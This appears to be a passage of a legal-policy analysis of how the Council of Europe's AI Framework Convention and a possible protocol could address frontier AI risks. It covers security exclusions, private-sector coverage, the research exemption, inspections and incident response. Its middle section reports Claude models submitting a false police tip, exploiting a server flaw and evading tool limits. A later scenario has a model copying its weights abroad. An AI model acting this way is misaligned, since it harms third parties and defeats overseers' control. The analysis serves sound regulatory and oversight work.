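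Government safety tests can be hard to classify. A test of whether a model resists shutdown concerns public safety, while a test of whether it can break into a power company's network also gives the government information about its enemies and its own defences. The same team may run both. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and a government that wanted to keep its results secret could cite such a name to argue that its tests fall under the national security exclusion. A protocol should therefore define safety tests by what they measure, whichever department runs them.

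The intelligence agency's model would normally be a copy of a general-purpose model that a company trains once and sells to many customers, so nobody can divide the training into a security part and a commercial part. The explanatory report's passage on dual-use systems suggests that the commercial purpose keeps the training within the convention. That would be enough for most purposes, because a test of the commercial model would reveal much about the agency's copy. But if the company later retrained the copy for secret work or removed its safeguards, the earlier test would be a much weaker guide to its behaviour.

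### How much frontier development is commercial?

Most frontier AI development falls outside the exclusions, which is the strongest argument that a protocol would still be useful. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, and says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also developing frontier models. All are companies or parts of companies that sell their models or release them for others to use. A protocol could impose duties on this work without regulating weapons.

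Commercial developers also supply governments. OpenAI has a contract with the US Department of Defense to provide AI services on classified systems. A duty to test and secure a model before delivery would also reduce the risk from the copies on those systems, although the company might be unable to monitor them there.

The reply would weaken if governments took over more of the work. A state that found the protocol inconvenient could fund a company's next training run through its defence ministry and call the whole project a defence matter. Wording from the European Commission's position could help, because an exclusion for systems developed *exclusively* for security or defence is narrower than one for anything related to them. A company that also planned to sell the model to the public could not use the narrower exclusion. Babická and Giacomin warn that military technology is often put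 to civilian use later, so the protocol should also apply its duties to a defence model before anyone puts it on the market.

A government could still keep a dangerous model entirely for its own use. Other Parties might never learn of it, and even a well-drafted protocol could do little about a secret project.

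## Would the convention bind the companies that train frontier models?

The convention binds states, so it would not directly bind the companies that train most frontier models. Article 3(1)(b) lets each state decide how much of the convention to apply to private companies. Article 3(3) also exempts most research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", so a model could escape before the convention's duties applied to it.

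### The choice each state makes

Each Party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For other private activity, the convention requires a Party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. The Party must declare how it will do so when it signs or ratifies. It can apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the convention's principles, remedies and risk-management duties, or take "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

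The treaty does not define these other measures. Under paragraph 29 of the explanatory report, they need not include new legislation and may be administrative or voluntary. A government must do more than acknowledge the risks, and it cannot use Article 3(1)(b) to limit its other human rights obligations. But it could ask developers to follow a voluntary code and argue that this was enough.

Suppose two states have ratified the convention, and each has a company training a model that can write code and access outside networks. One state applies Chapters II to VI to its company, so Article 16 requires it to have measures for monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing. The other relies on a safety policy that its company has published. If that company drops the policy to keep up with a competitor, it breaks no law. Its government would have to address the risk in some other way,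 but the treaty sets no deadline or minimum standard.

The clause was a compromise. Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to leave the private sector out of the treaty altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States and Google DeepMind in London, so the governments with the most influence over frontier developers were reportedly among the least willing to accept binding rules for them.

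In an opinion she drafted for the Parliamentary Assembly in April 2024, Ævarsdóttir called the different treatment of private companies a "significant loophole". She argued that it left states unable to predict one another's obligations, and that human rights law already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors. She urged all Council of Europe members to apply Chapters II to VI to companies in full. She could only hope that regular reporting and peer pressure would persuade non-members that chose otherwise to do the same.

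The draft opinion also proposed an article to protect whistleblowers, but the final convention does not contain one. Such an article would matter more for frontier AI than for a recruitment tool, because a rejected job applicant may suspect that something went wrong, but often only a company's staff know how an unreleased model behaves.

### Norway, Ukraine and the European Union

By 23 October 2026, only three of the 21 signatories had declared how they would treat private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Their declarations differ widely.

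| | Norway | Ukraine | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 September 2024, on signing | 15 May 2025, on signing | 15 May 2026, on ratifying |
| Choice | Applies Chapters II to VI | Takes other appropriate measures | Applies Chapters II to VI through its AI Act |
| Private activities it covers | All | All not already covered as work for public authorities | Placing AI systems on the market, making them available and using them in the EU |
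| Measures it names | None | None | The AI Act, with other EU law where relevant |

Norway's declaration is the broadest and would apply Article 16 to companies at every stage of a system's life, subject to the research exemption. Norway would still have the discretion that Article 16 gives every Party, so applying the article in full would not guarantee strict rules.

Ukraine has promised to act but did not specify in its declaration whether it would do so through a statute, ministry guidance or a voluntary code.

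The EU's declaration is the most informative, because the AI Act's requirements are public. But the declaration's list of activities omits development and training. A company that only trained a model in Paris might not be using an AI system in the EU, but it would be if it also used the model in its office there, even without releasing it.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed without making a declaration. They don't have to make one until they ratify, so nobody yet knows which option the states with the largest AI companies would choose. If the United States ratified and relied on voluntary measures, the convention would add little to what American developers already do.

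### The research exemption

Even when Chapters II to VI apply in full, Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless "testing or similar activities" are done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Babická and Giacomin point out that the original version of the treaty expressly covered design and development, and object that the final text gives no method for identifying potentially harmful research.

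The Council of Europe limits the exemption in its commentary. Once developers make systems available, those systems should in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development". A regulator could then ask how a company had trained and tested its model. This gives developers a reason to keep good records from the start, but the rule would not help if a model escaped before release, and it would not apply to a model the company never released.

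Loss of control could begin during training. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The tasks may involve running code or browsing websites. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude has internet access in some of Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments. A model can therefore act on outside systems before training is complete.

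Training of this kind is arguably an activity "similar" to testing, and a model with internet access could plainly interfere with someone's rights. A training run in a sealed environment is harder to classify. Its developer would argue that the model cannot affect anyone, which is true only if the model cannot escape. Somebody has to assess the risk of escape to know whether the exemption applies, but the exemption removes the duty to make that assessment. A cautious government could require one anyway, while others could accept the developer's word.

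### Does internal use make a model "available"?

Neither the convention nor the explanatory report settles whether giving a model to a company's own engineers counts as making it available for use.

The ordinary meaning of the words suggests that it does. A model that 2,000 engineers use every day is available for use, at least to them. The drafters did not write "available on the market", the phrase that EU product law uses for supplying something to others. Article 3(3) exempts only research and development, and using an unreleased model to write the company's billing software is neither.

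A developer could reply that the explanatory report lists "supply" and "making the systems available for use" as one lifecycle stage, which suggests handing the system to somebody else. The developer could add that its engineers test the model by working with it, so their daily use is part of its development.

The first reading is more convincing for ordinary work. It also fits the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which says the exemption covers systems used "exclusively for research and development". A model that also does routine engineering would not qualify. But a company could use an unreleased model only to design its successors, which is clearly research, and METR treats the automation of AI research as a danger in its own right. The first reading would therefore still exempt one of the most worrying kinds of internal use.

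The answer also determines when testing must happen. Article 16(2)(g) requires testing, where appropriate, before a developer makes a system available "for first use". If internal use counts as first use, the company must test the model before its engineers get access. Otherwise it could use the model internally for months and test it shortly before release.

### What the exemption leaves in place

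Article 3(3) leaves two other provisions in force for research. One is Article 13, under which states are "called upon" to enable controlled environments for testing, supervised by their authorities. This encourages states to provide such environments but does not oblige any developer to use them.

Article 25(2) is stronger. Parties "shall, as appropriate," exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. If a British regulator learned that an unreleased model had tried to copy itself to outside servers, Britain would have good reason to tell other Parties, even if Article 16 did not apply to the model.

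But a government can share only the information it has. Article 25(2) does not require companies to tell their governments anything, and a state that relies on voluntary measures might not require them to either.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

These rules might apply to cases like those in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), which describes Claude models acting on real websites and servers in ways the company had not intended. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less serious than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had disclosed earlier.

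In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

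The model sent the tip on 18 July, and the police website marked it as spam. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

In other cases, models got around technical limits. Rijo reports that one model exploited a software flaw on a university server, and that in another case a model queried a state agency's database without paying its fee. Models also used link shorteners to evade limits on their tool for fetching web pages.

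The table shows how Article 3(3) would apply to these events and to the earlier break-ins if the United States were a Party that had chosen full application. Anthropic did not always name the model, so some answers depend on whether it had already been released.

| Event | Does the research exemption apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to the police | No | Haiku 4.5 was already available to customers |
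| Commands run on a university server | No | Even if the model was unreleased, the run reached a real system that could hold personal data |
| Database queried without paying | Probably, if the model was unreleased | Avoiding a fee does not normally interfere with human rights, though access to private records could |
| Link shorteners used to evade a limit | Yes, if the model was unreleased | Nobody's rights were at stake |
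| Routine internal work by an unreleased model | Probably not | The model is in use, and the work is not research |
| Break-ins by unreleased models during cybersecurity tests | No | The tests reached outside organisations' systems |

The exemption depends on whether an activity could affect people's rights, which is a poor guide to what the activity shows about the model. The model that evaded a limit on a web tool harmed nobody, but its behaviour is closer to loss of control than a false tip is, because it got around a restriction on its own actions. According to Fortune, Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as instructed. A regulator concerned about loss of control would want to know about persistence well before it hurt anyone.

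Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that an internal research model was among those involved in the break-ins. The accidental internet connection meant that the tests could interfere with people's rights, so they fell outside the exemption. But because Anthropic believed the environment was closed, it would have had no reason to apply the convention's duties until after the incident.

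The treaty might not have prevented these events even if it had covered them, because Article 16 sets no standard for monitoring or testing. Anthropic responded more specifically by cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Voluntary disclosure partly worked here. Anthropic published the cases, briefed the White House and notified the agencies. But as Rijo notes, the company did not say how many incidents there were or how often they occurred, and nobody outside it had verified the account. The company also still decided what to publish.

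### What the EU already requires

The EU's AI Act covers much of what the convention leaves out. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". A model is classed this way if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach this threshold in about 29 days. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models that used less computing power.

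A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it, so notice can be due before training ends. Article 55 of the Act also requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity

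The Act does not spell out how to do this, but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 does. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Under the code, a company must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, run lighter evaluations at set points during development, and give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. If a model copies its own weights to outside servers, the company normally has five days to report the breach. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

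These duties have been legally binding since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, so as of late 2026 it has had only a few months to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act is less clear about models that stay inside a company. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals suggests that developers need not comply for models they use only for certain internal processes, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals explain the law but do not create duties. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training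 run, so there is a good case that a company's duties begin during training if it intends to sell the model in Europe. The Act probably would not cover a model that an American company trained in California, used only there and never offered in the EU.

A protocol could extend similar duties to countries outside the EU and cover models that their developers never sell. Most of the technical content already exists, and companies that sell in Europe already have to do much of the work. Governments that regard the AI Act as too burdensome might reject the protocol because it resembles the Act.

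### Who would negotiate for the EU's members?

France and Germany cannot join the convention separately from the EU. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the European Union, which represents the EU's governments and is unrelated to the Council of Europe, found that the convention largely overlaps with the AI Act. Under EU law, only the Union may conclude a treaty that could affect common rules in this way. One ratification therefore covers all 27 countries, none of which has signed the convention itself.

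The same decision leaves open who would have competence over a protocol, because it requires a separate assessment for each future agreement, including any on AI. The EU would have a strong case for exclusive competence over duties to evaluate models and report incidents, because the AI Act already covers them. The case would be weaker for research before a model reaches the market, which the Act mostly leaves out, and for anything that touches national security, which remains each country's responsibility. A protocol that covered all of these might have to be a "mixed" agreement, which the EU and its member states join together.

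If the EU had exclusive competence, the Commission would negotiate with a mandate from the member governments. The European Parliament would probably have to consent before the EU could ratify. The EU took 20 months to ratify the convention after signing it. The Commission would have good reason to seek a text close to the AI Act, because a stricter protocol could require the EU to amend its own law.

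The 27 EU countries would still vote individually in the Committee of Ministers, but on matters of exclusive competence they would be expected under EU law to support a common position. Voting together, they could block a protocol, and if all 46 members voted for or against, they would need only four more votes to adopt one.

A mixed protocol would create a technical problem because the model clauses would require each state to join the convention before or when it ratified the protocol, and the EU's members have not joined. The protocol could solve this by letting them participate on the basis of the EU's ratification. Alternatively, the EU could authorise its members to join the convention too. The Council of the European Union has already provided for this if the EU does not get 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties.

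### One rule from training onwards

To bind frontier developers reliably, a protocol would need to remove the choice in Article 3(1)(b) for them and require every state that ratifies it to impose the duties by law. States could still decide which regulator to use and how to punish violations, but a voluntary code alone would not be enough.

The rule would also have to apply from the start of training through internal use, despite the exemption in Article 3(3). Before training a model, a developer cannot be sure what it will be able to do, so a threshold based on computing power would be a practical trigger at this stage. Tests of the model's capabilities could then determine whether stricter duties applied. The protocol should state that giving a model to the developer's own staff counts as use, including when they use it for AI research.

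Universities and small companies would have reason to object if these duties applied to all research. A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would exempt nearly all of them, since few organisations can afford a training run that large. But developers are likely to need less computing power over time to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold would eventually miss some dangerous models. The parties would need to be able to update the threshold and to designate individual models that fall below it.

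The political objection is harder to answer. A mandatory rule would take away the flexibility that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel reportedly wanted in 2024. Some or all of them might refuse to join the protocol, and European states could then impose duties on American companies only through those companies' operations or sales in Europe. A compromise might let a state rely on its existing law if that law imposed equivalent duties on every frontier developer. States would then keep some choice of method but could not rely on a company's promises.

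## What could the Conference of the Parties do about a dangerous model?

The Conference of the Parties could discuss a dangerous model, recommend a response and help governments share what they know. It could not inspect the model, order the developer to shut it down or penalise a government that ignored its advice. The convention leaves such powers to national authorities, so a protocol would have to create any international ones. Its drafters could draw on the Council of Europe's existing inspection committee, cybercrime committee and medicines directorate, which has a network of laboratories.

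### How the Conference would work

Each Party sends representatives to the Conference. Under Article 23 of the convention, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it "whenever necessary" and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks. One Party cannot force a meeting. A majority would be three Parties if the convention had five, or 11 if all 21 signatories had joined.

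In paragraph 131 of the explanatory report, the Council of Europe first describes the Secretary General as convening the Conference as appropriate, but then adds that the Conference "can only be convened" at the request of a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers. The treaty's wording should prevail, since the explanatory report is not authoritative. But a Secretary General reluctant to embarrass a government could cite paragraph 131 as a reason to wait.

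The Conference's main tool is recommending how to interpret and apply the convention. Its recommendations are not binding, but the drafters expected the Parties to take them into account in good faith. For frontier AI, a particularly useful recommendation could be that, under the research exemption in Article 3(3), a model counts as available for use once the developer's own engineers work with it. Governments that agreed would then have a shared basis for applying the convention to internal use.

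Nobody has yet written the rules that will determine how easily the Conference could adopt such a recommendation. Article 23 requires consensus for the rules of procedure but sets no majority for other decisions. If the rules also required consensus for recommendations, the state where a dangerous model was developed could block any criticism of how it had handled the matter. The voting rule may therefore be the Conference's most important decision in its first year.

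Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference within two years of joining and "periodically" after that. The reports cover what a government has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies, so they will mostly describe laws and policies. A government does not have to mention a particular model or incident. If the convention entered into force on 1 May 2027, the first reports would be due by 1 May 2029. A model that escaped in June 2027 might not appear in a report for nearly two years. The Conference decides the format of the reports and could ask for a section on serious incidents, but the reports would still arrive too late to help in an emergency.

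Member states pay for the Conference through the Council of Europe's ordinary budget. Each Party from outside the organisation must contribute an amount agreed with the Committee of Ministers, so the United States would have to negotiate a payment if it ratified. The explanatory report allows such a Party to pay within the limits its legislature has approved, which makes these contributions hard to predict.

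### What the convention leaves to national authorities

Most of the power is at national level. Under Article 26, each Party must have at least one body that oversees compliance with the convention, acts independently and has "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". This is one of the convention's firmer duties. If a government gave the job to an office where no one understood frontier models, other Parties could fairly argue that it had broken Article 26.

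The same article limits the body to overseeing compliance with the convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". If a state has chosen to rely on a voluntary code for private companies, its oversight body may have little to check except whether the companies follow it.

Other Parties would also have difficulty pursuing a complaint. Under Article 29, Parties in a dispute must negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. They can take the dispute to the Conference if both agree, but the Conference can only help them reach a friendly settlement, not issue a ruling. No court or arbitrator has jurisdiction under the convention.

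These articles give no one outside a country the right to enter a laboratory, test a model or read a developer's logs. The convention sets no deadline for reporting an incident and no sanctions for breaking its rules. The Conference can restrict certain states' participation, but only after the Council of Europe has expelled them or cut off relations. The general law of treaties would add little. It sometimes allows states to suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but suspending safety duties would make little sense as a response to a government that had neglected them.

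These omissions matter less for the problems the drafters mainly had in mind. A discriminatory recruitment tool does its damage over months, and courts or regulators can often correct it. But an escaped model could copy itself many times before any state had requested a meeting of the Conference.

### An escape, step by step

Suppose the convention is in force, with Britain and Norway among its Parties. A British company's unreleased model copies its weights to rented servers in Norway. Staff discover this and shut down the original, but by then some copies have moved to a country outside the convention.

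| Who might need to tell whom | Does the convention require it? |
|---|---|
| The company tells the British government | Not expressly. Article 14 requires states to ensure that authorised bodies receive relevant information about some systems, but it sets no deadline and may not cover unreleased ones |
| Britain tells Norway | Only "as appropriate", under Article 25(2), with no deadline |
| Britain tells the other Parties | The same |
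| Britain tells the Conference | No, apart from its periodic report on laws and policies |
| A Party tells the country outside the convention | No, but Article 25(2) encourages Parties to involve such countries |
| Anyone tells the public | No |

A sensible British government would telephone Norway as soon as it knew of the danger. According to the explanatory report, the Parties owe one another "the greatest measure of assistance" in achieving the convention's purpose, so Norway would have grounds to complain if Britain kept quiet. But Britain could reply that it was still checking the facts, or that it did not consider an early warning appropriate.

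If Norway wanted a meeting of the Conference on Tuesday, it would have to persuade the Secretary General, a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers. The Committee might be the quickest, because the ministers' deputies are based in Strasbourg and usually meet every week. The convention sets no minimum notice period. The rules of procedure could allow an online meeting within a day or require papers weeks in advance. If the escape happened before the Parties had agreed any rules, they would have to improvise a procedure.

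Once it met, the Conference could ask Britain what had happened and circulate the answer. It could recommend that every Party tell hosting companies to look for copies of the model, presenting this as a way to address adverse impacts under Article 16(3). It could also invite the developer to a public hearing, but it could not compel the developer to attend. It could not require Norway to disconnect a server, and it could not impose a moratorium on similar models, because Article 16(4) leaves that decision to each Party.

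The British and Norwegian authorities would therefore have to contain the model under their own laws. If Norway later argued that Britain had supervised the company badly, Britain could negotiate for as long as it liked and refuse to involve the Conference.

The Conference would probably be more useful some months later, when it could compare how the Parties had responded, recommend a common interpretation of Article 16 and consider whether to supplement the treaty. It can do none of this until the convention enters into force. CDNET is looking after the convention for now, but it cannot speak for the Parties because there are none yet.

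The Parties could fix some of this without a protocol. Their rules of procedure could provide for online meetings at short notice, a list of emergency contacts and a small group that follows incidents between meetings. These would cost little. However, one determined government could block them, and none of them would require a company to report anything.

### Three bodies that a protocol could copy

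The table compares the Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), the Cybercrime Convention Committee and the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM). The staff figures come from the CPT's report for 2025 and EDQM (2025), and the budget figure comes from the Council of Europe's (2023) draft programme for 2024–2027.

| | CPT | Cybercrime Convention Committee | EDQM |
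|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A 1987 convention on preventing torture | Article 46 of the Budapest Convention | A 1964 convention on a European Pharmacopoeia |
| Main power | Visiting places of detention | Reviewing how Parties apply the convention and publishing guidance | Supporting and publishing quality standards for medicines |
| States covered | All 46 member states | 84 Parties | 39 states |
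| Staff or budget | 42 members and a secretariat of 28 | Part of a programme with a planned €35.8 million for 2024 | More than 400 staff |

### The right to visit

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) is the obvious precedent for inspections. The preamble to the Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture and Inhuman or Degrading Treatment* (1987) notes that the European Convention on Human Rights works through complaints from people who say they are already victims, and the signatories wanted to add a preventive system "based on visits". A catastrophic-risk protocol could use the same kind of system to protect the right to life, so inspectors would not have to wait until someone could show that a model had put them in imminent danger.

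The CPT must notify a government before visiting, but it may then go to any place of detention at any time. Once inside, it has unlimited access, can interview detainees in private and can speak to anyone who may have relevant information. At an AI company, private interviews would be at least as valuable as access to the building, because engineers may know about problems that their managers have not reported.

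A government can object to the time or place of a CPT visit only in exceptional circumstances and on a short list of grounds, one of which is national defence. It must then immediately start talks with the committee about how the visit can go ahead. The CPT's mandate includes military detention facilities, so the convention that established it is another Council of Europe treaty that covers some military sites even though the organisation's Statute excludes defence. A protocol could copy the rules on objections for a laboratory that does both commercial and defence work, letting the government postpone a visit or move it to another part of the site without cancelling it.

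In return for access, the CPT sends its report confidentially to the government concerned and publishes it only if that government asks. If a government refuses to co-operate or to improve conditions, the only penalty the committee can impose is a public statement, which requires a two-thirds majority.

Confidentiality has worked well with most governments. By the end of 2025, the CPT had sent about 520 reports to the Council of Europe's current members, and only 23 remained unpublished. Eighteen states have agreed in advance to the publication of every report. Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, had allowed the publication of only four of its 27 reports, leaving as many unpublished as all 46 current members combined. Its withdrawal from the convention took effect on 1 November 2026. Publication seems to depend on whether a government cares about its reputation in Europe,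 so the CPT has little influence over a state that doesn't.

Complete confidentiality about inspections of frontier AI would be dangerous. If inspectors found that a model had copied itself abroad, the other Parties would need to know that day. A protocol could keep model weights, security details and trade secrets confidential while requiring inspectors to warn any country at risk.

The cost of inspections is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. In 2025 the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture spent 208 days on 22 visits to 20 countries and inspected 182 places of detention, according to the Council of Europe. Far fewer than 182 companies train frontier models. Each AI inspection would take more specialised work, though. Inspectors can see that a cell is overcrowded, but they would learn almost nothing about a model by walking through a data centre, so they would need to run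 their own tests, read training logs and check whether the company's monitoring worked.

The CPT's rules would also have to change in other ways:

- The CPT visits places where a public authority holds people. An AI protocol would have to require states to open private companies' premises and computers, which many could not do without new legislation.
- The CPT adopts its reports at plenary meetings, of which it held three in 2025. It can send urgent observations to a government at once, and AI inspectors would have to rely on that power much more often.
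- A state can exceptionally refuse a particular expert. So few people can test frontier models that repeated refusals could ruin an inspection.
- A state must give 12 months' notice to leave the torture convention but only about three to leave the AI convention. Under the model clauses, leaving the AI convention would also end membership of the protocol, so a government could escape an unwelcome inspection fairly quickly unless the drafters wrote a longer period for the protocol's own duties.

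A bigger problem is that only European states have joined the torture convention. The Committee of Ministers has been able to invite other states since 2002, but it has never done so. The record of the CPT, the convention's visiting committee, therefore shows that European governments will accept intrusive visits from a body they trust, but it is not evidence that the United States would let a committee based in Strasbourg examine an American company's unreleased model.

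### Contact points at any hour

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a better precedent for the first hours of an emergency. Article 35 requires each Party to have a contact point that others can reach at any time. The contact point must immediately provide or arrange help with cybercrime investigations, including technical advice, preserving data and locating suspects. One Party can ask another to have a hosting company preserve data for at least 60 days, so that evidence is not lost while lawyers prepare a formal request.

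British and Norwegian police could already use this network for the escaped model, at least at first. Investigators would not know immediately whether a person or the model had copied the weights, and the network exists to handle crimes like the theft of weights by a hacker. But the offences in the Budapest Convention require someone to act intentionally. If it became clear that no human had committed a crime, the legal basis for further help would be doubtful.

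Preserving data would help investigators understand what had happened, but it would not stop the model. Norway would need a separate power to cut the model's running copies off from the internet.

A protocol could close both gaps by creating a network for AI incidents that Parties could use even when no crime was suspected. Each Party would name a contact point, warn any country where copies of the model might be running, and ensure that an authority could order a hosting company to isolate a server. Many governments could give the job to their existing cybercrime contact point and add a few AI specialists. This would be the easiest part of the protocol to negotiate, because every state would gain from the warnings without having to admit foreign inspectors.

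The Cybercrime Convention Committee, which brings together the Parties to the Budapest Convention, is also an encouraging precedent for the Conference. Article 46 gives it a mandate much like the Conference's, under which the Parties consult periodically on how well the treaty is working, exchange information and consider additions. On that slim basis, the committee has assessed how governments apply particular articles, drafted the electronic evidence protocol, and published guidance on how the treaty covers threats it does not mention, such as botnets (networks of hijacked computers). This guidance is not binding either.

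The comparison with cybercrime probably overstates what the Conference could do. Police forces seldom have a reason to protect a cybercriminal, but a government asked about a frontier model may be protecting one of its most valuable companies.

### Standards and laboratories

The EDQM supports the European Pharmacopoeia, a collection of quality requirements for medicines and their ingredients. Medicines must meet these requirements to be approved in Europe, according to CPHI Online's *EDQM, Council of Europe*. The EDQM also supplies reference standards (samples of known quality that laboratories use for comparison) and certificates that manufacturers can include in their applications for approval.

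States that joined the 1964 European Pharmacopoeia convention agreed to make the pharmacopoeia's standards for medicines official in their own countries. The standards are separate from the convention, and a commission of national delegations adopts and revises them, so a new purity test takes effect without another round of ratifications. An AI protocol could keep its tests for dangerous capabilities up to date in the same way.

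The EDQM also co-ordinates a network of official laboratories. According to the EDQM, their work includes testing active ingredients, stockpiled medicines and falsified products. They have also tested medicines for nitrosamines, a group of impurities that can cause cancer. When an unexpected hazard turns up in a product sold across Europe, the laboratories can share methods and divide the work, so a small country does not need to be able to do everything itself.

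National AI institutes could work in the same way. They could agree on how to test whether a model can copy itself or evade monitoring, and repeat one another's tests to check the results. They could also share a set of test tasks, kept secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

Models are much harder to test than medicines. A tablet's chemical content does not change when it is measured, but a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Researchers also still disagree about which results would show that a model was dangerous, whereas chemists agree on what purity means. An early AI standard might have to specify only how to carry out and document a test, with the pass mark set later.

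The pharmacopoeia also gets much of its force from control over sales, because a manufacturer that ignores it cannot sell in Europe, wherever its factory is. A protocol could put the same pressure on American AI companies that want European customers, but that pressure would not apply to models the companies keep in-house.

### Does the Council of Europe have the expertise?

Critics could reasonably object that a human-rights organisation should not judge AI models. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* prioritises human rights, transparency and accountability, ethical use and international collaboration, none of which requires staff who can tell whether a model has sabotaged a test.

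The EDQM shows that the organisation can run technical work, but it took decades to build and has money that the AI team lacks. In the draft budget for 2024, the programme that includes medicines had €83.5 million in separate budgets on top of €9.6 million from the ordinary budget. The separate budgets also paid for other bodies, but the EDQM earns much of its own income by selling standards and certificates to industry. Artificial intelligence was in a programme with cybercrime, data protection, corruption, terrorism and sport, which together had €9.5 million from the ordinary budget. About 62% of that programme's planned total was to come from voluntary and EU contributions, most of which were not yet secured when the organisation drafted the budget.

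Article 23(6) of the AI convention lets the Conference propose "appropriate ways to engage relevant expertise" to the Committee of Ministers, but it does not let the Conference hire experts on its own or give those experts a right to see a model. The torture convention goes much further by letting the CPT choose experts to take on visits and giving them the same duty of independence as its members. A protocol should copy that rule and provide a budget for it.

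Companies could supply some of the knowledge. In October 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) announced a co-operation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI. The agreement may help officials understand the technology, but Microsoft develops frontier models, so its advice could not replace an independent test.

National AI security institutes are the more promising source. Britain's already tests frontier models, though largely by agreement with their developers. The explanatory report allows a state to place its Article 26 oversight within a government body that assesses AI systems, provided the body is functionally independent. A government could designate its institute for this role, give it legal powers to demand access and connect it with other institutes through the protocol. The secretariat in Strasbourg would organise visits, maintain the contact list and publish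 agreed tests, which is work the Council of Europe has experience doing.

This would leave smaller states dependent on a few institutes, mostly in countries with their own AI companies to protect. An institute might hesitate to report that its country's leading developer had lost control of a model. To reduce that conflict of interest, the protocol could require an institute from a second country to take part in the most important tests. The developer's government would then have to let foreign experts work with a model it might prefer to keep within the country.

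## Which states would be bound?

A protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, and under the Council of Europe's model clauses, those states would also have to join the convention. The United States and the United Kingdom have signed the convention but not ratified it, and China cannot join unless every Party agrees to invite it. For the next few years, a protocol would probably apply to most frontier developers only through their sales in Europe.

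### Three ways to join

Article 30(1) opens the convention to the Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and the non-member states that took part in drafting it. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office lists 11 such non-members. Seven are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others are Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. All 11 can sign and ratify the convention without anyone's permission.

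Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed the Framework Convention. Australia has not, although its ambassador for cyber affairs praised the treaty in December 2024 for setting clear principles without being "overly onerous or prescriptive" (Digital Watch, *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights*, 2024). Among Council of Europe members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye are missing from the Dutch Treaty Database's list of signatories. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

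Every other country needs an invitation under Article 31, and the Committee of Ministers cannot issue one until the convention is in force. By custom, the country's foreign minister or an authorised diplomat writes to the Secretary General to request it. The secretariat then consults all 46 Council of Europe members, including those that have not joined the convention, and any Parties from outside the organisation. The invitation needs the two-thirds majority that the Committee requires for treaties, and every Party must agree. It lapses after five years.

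A country that joined this way would not need a second invitation to join a protocol. Under the Council of Europe's *Modèle de clauses finales pour les conventions, protocoles additionnels et protocoles d'amendement* (2017), any Party to a convention may join its additional protocol once the protocol is in force.

### What unanimity means for China

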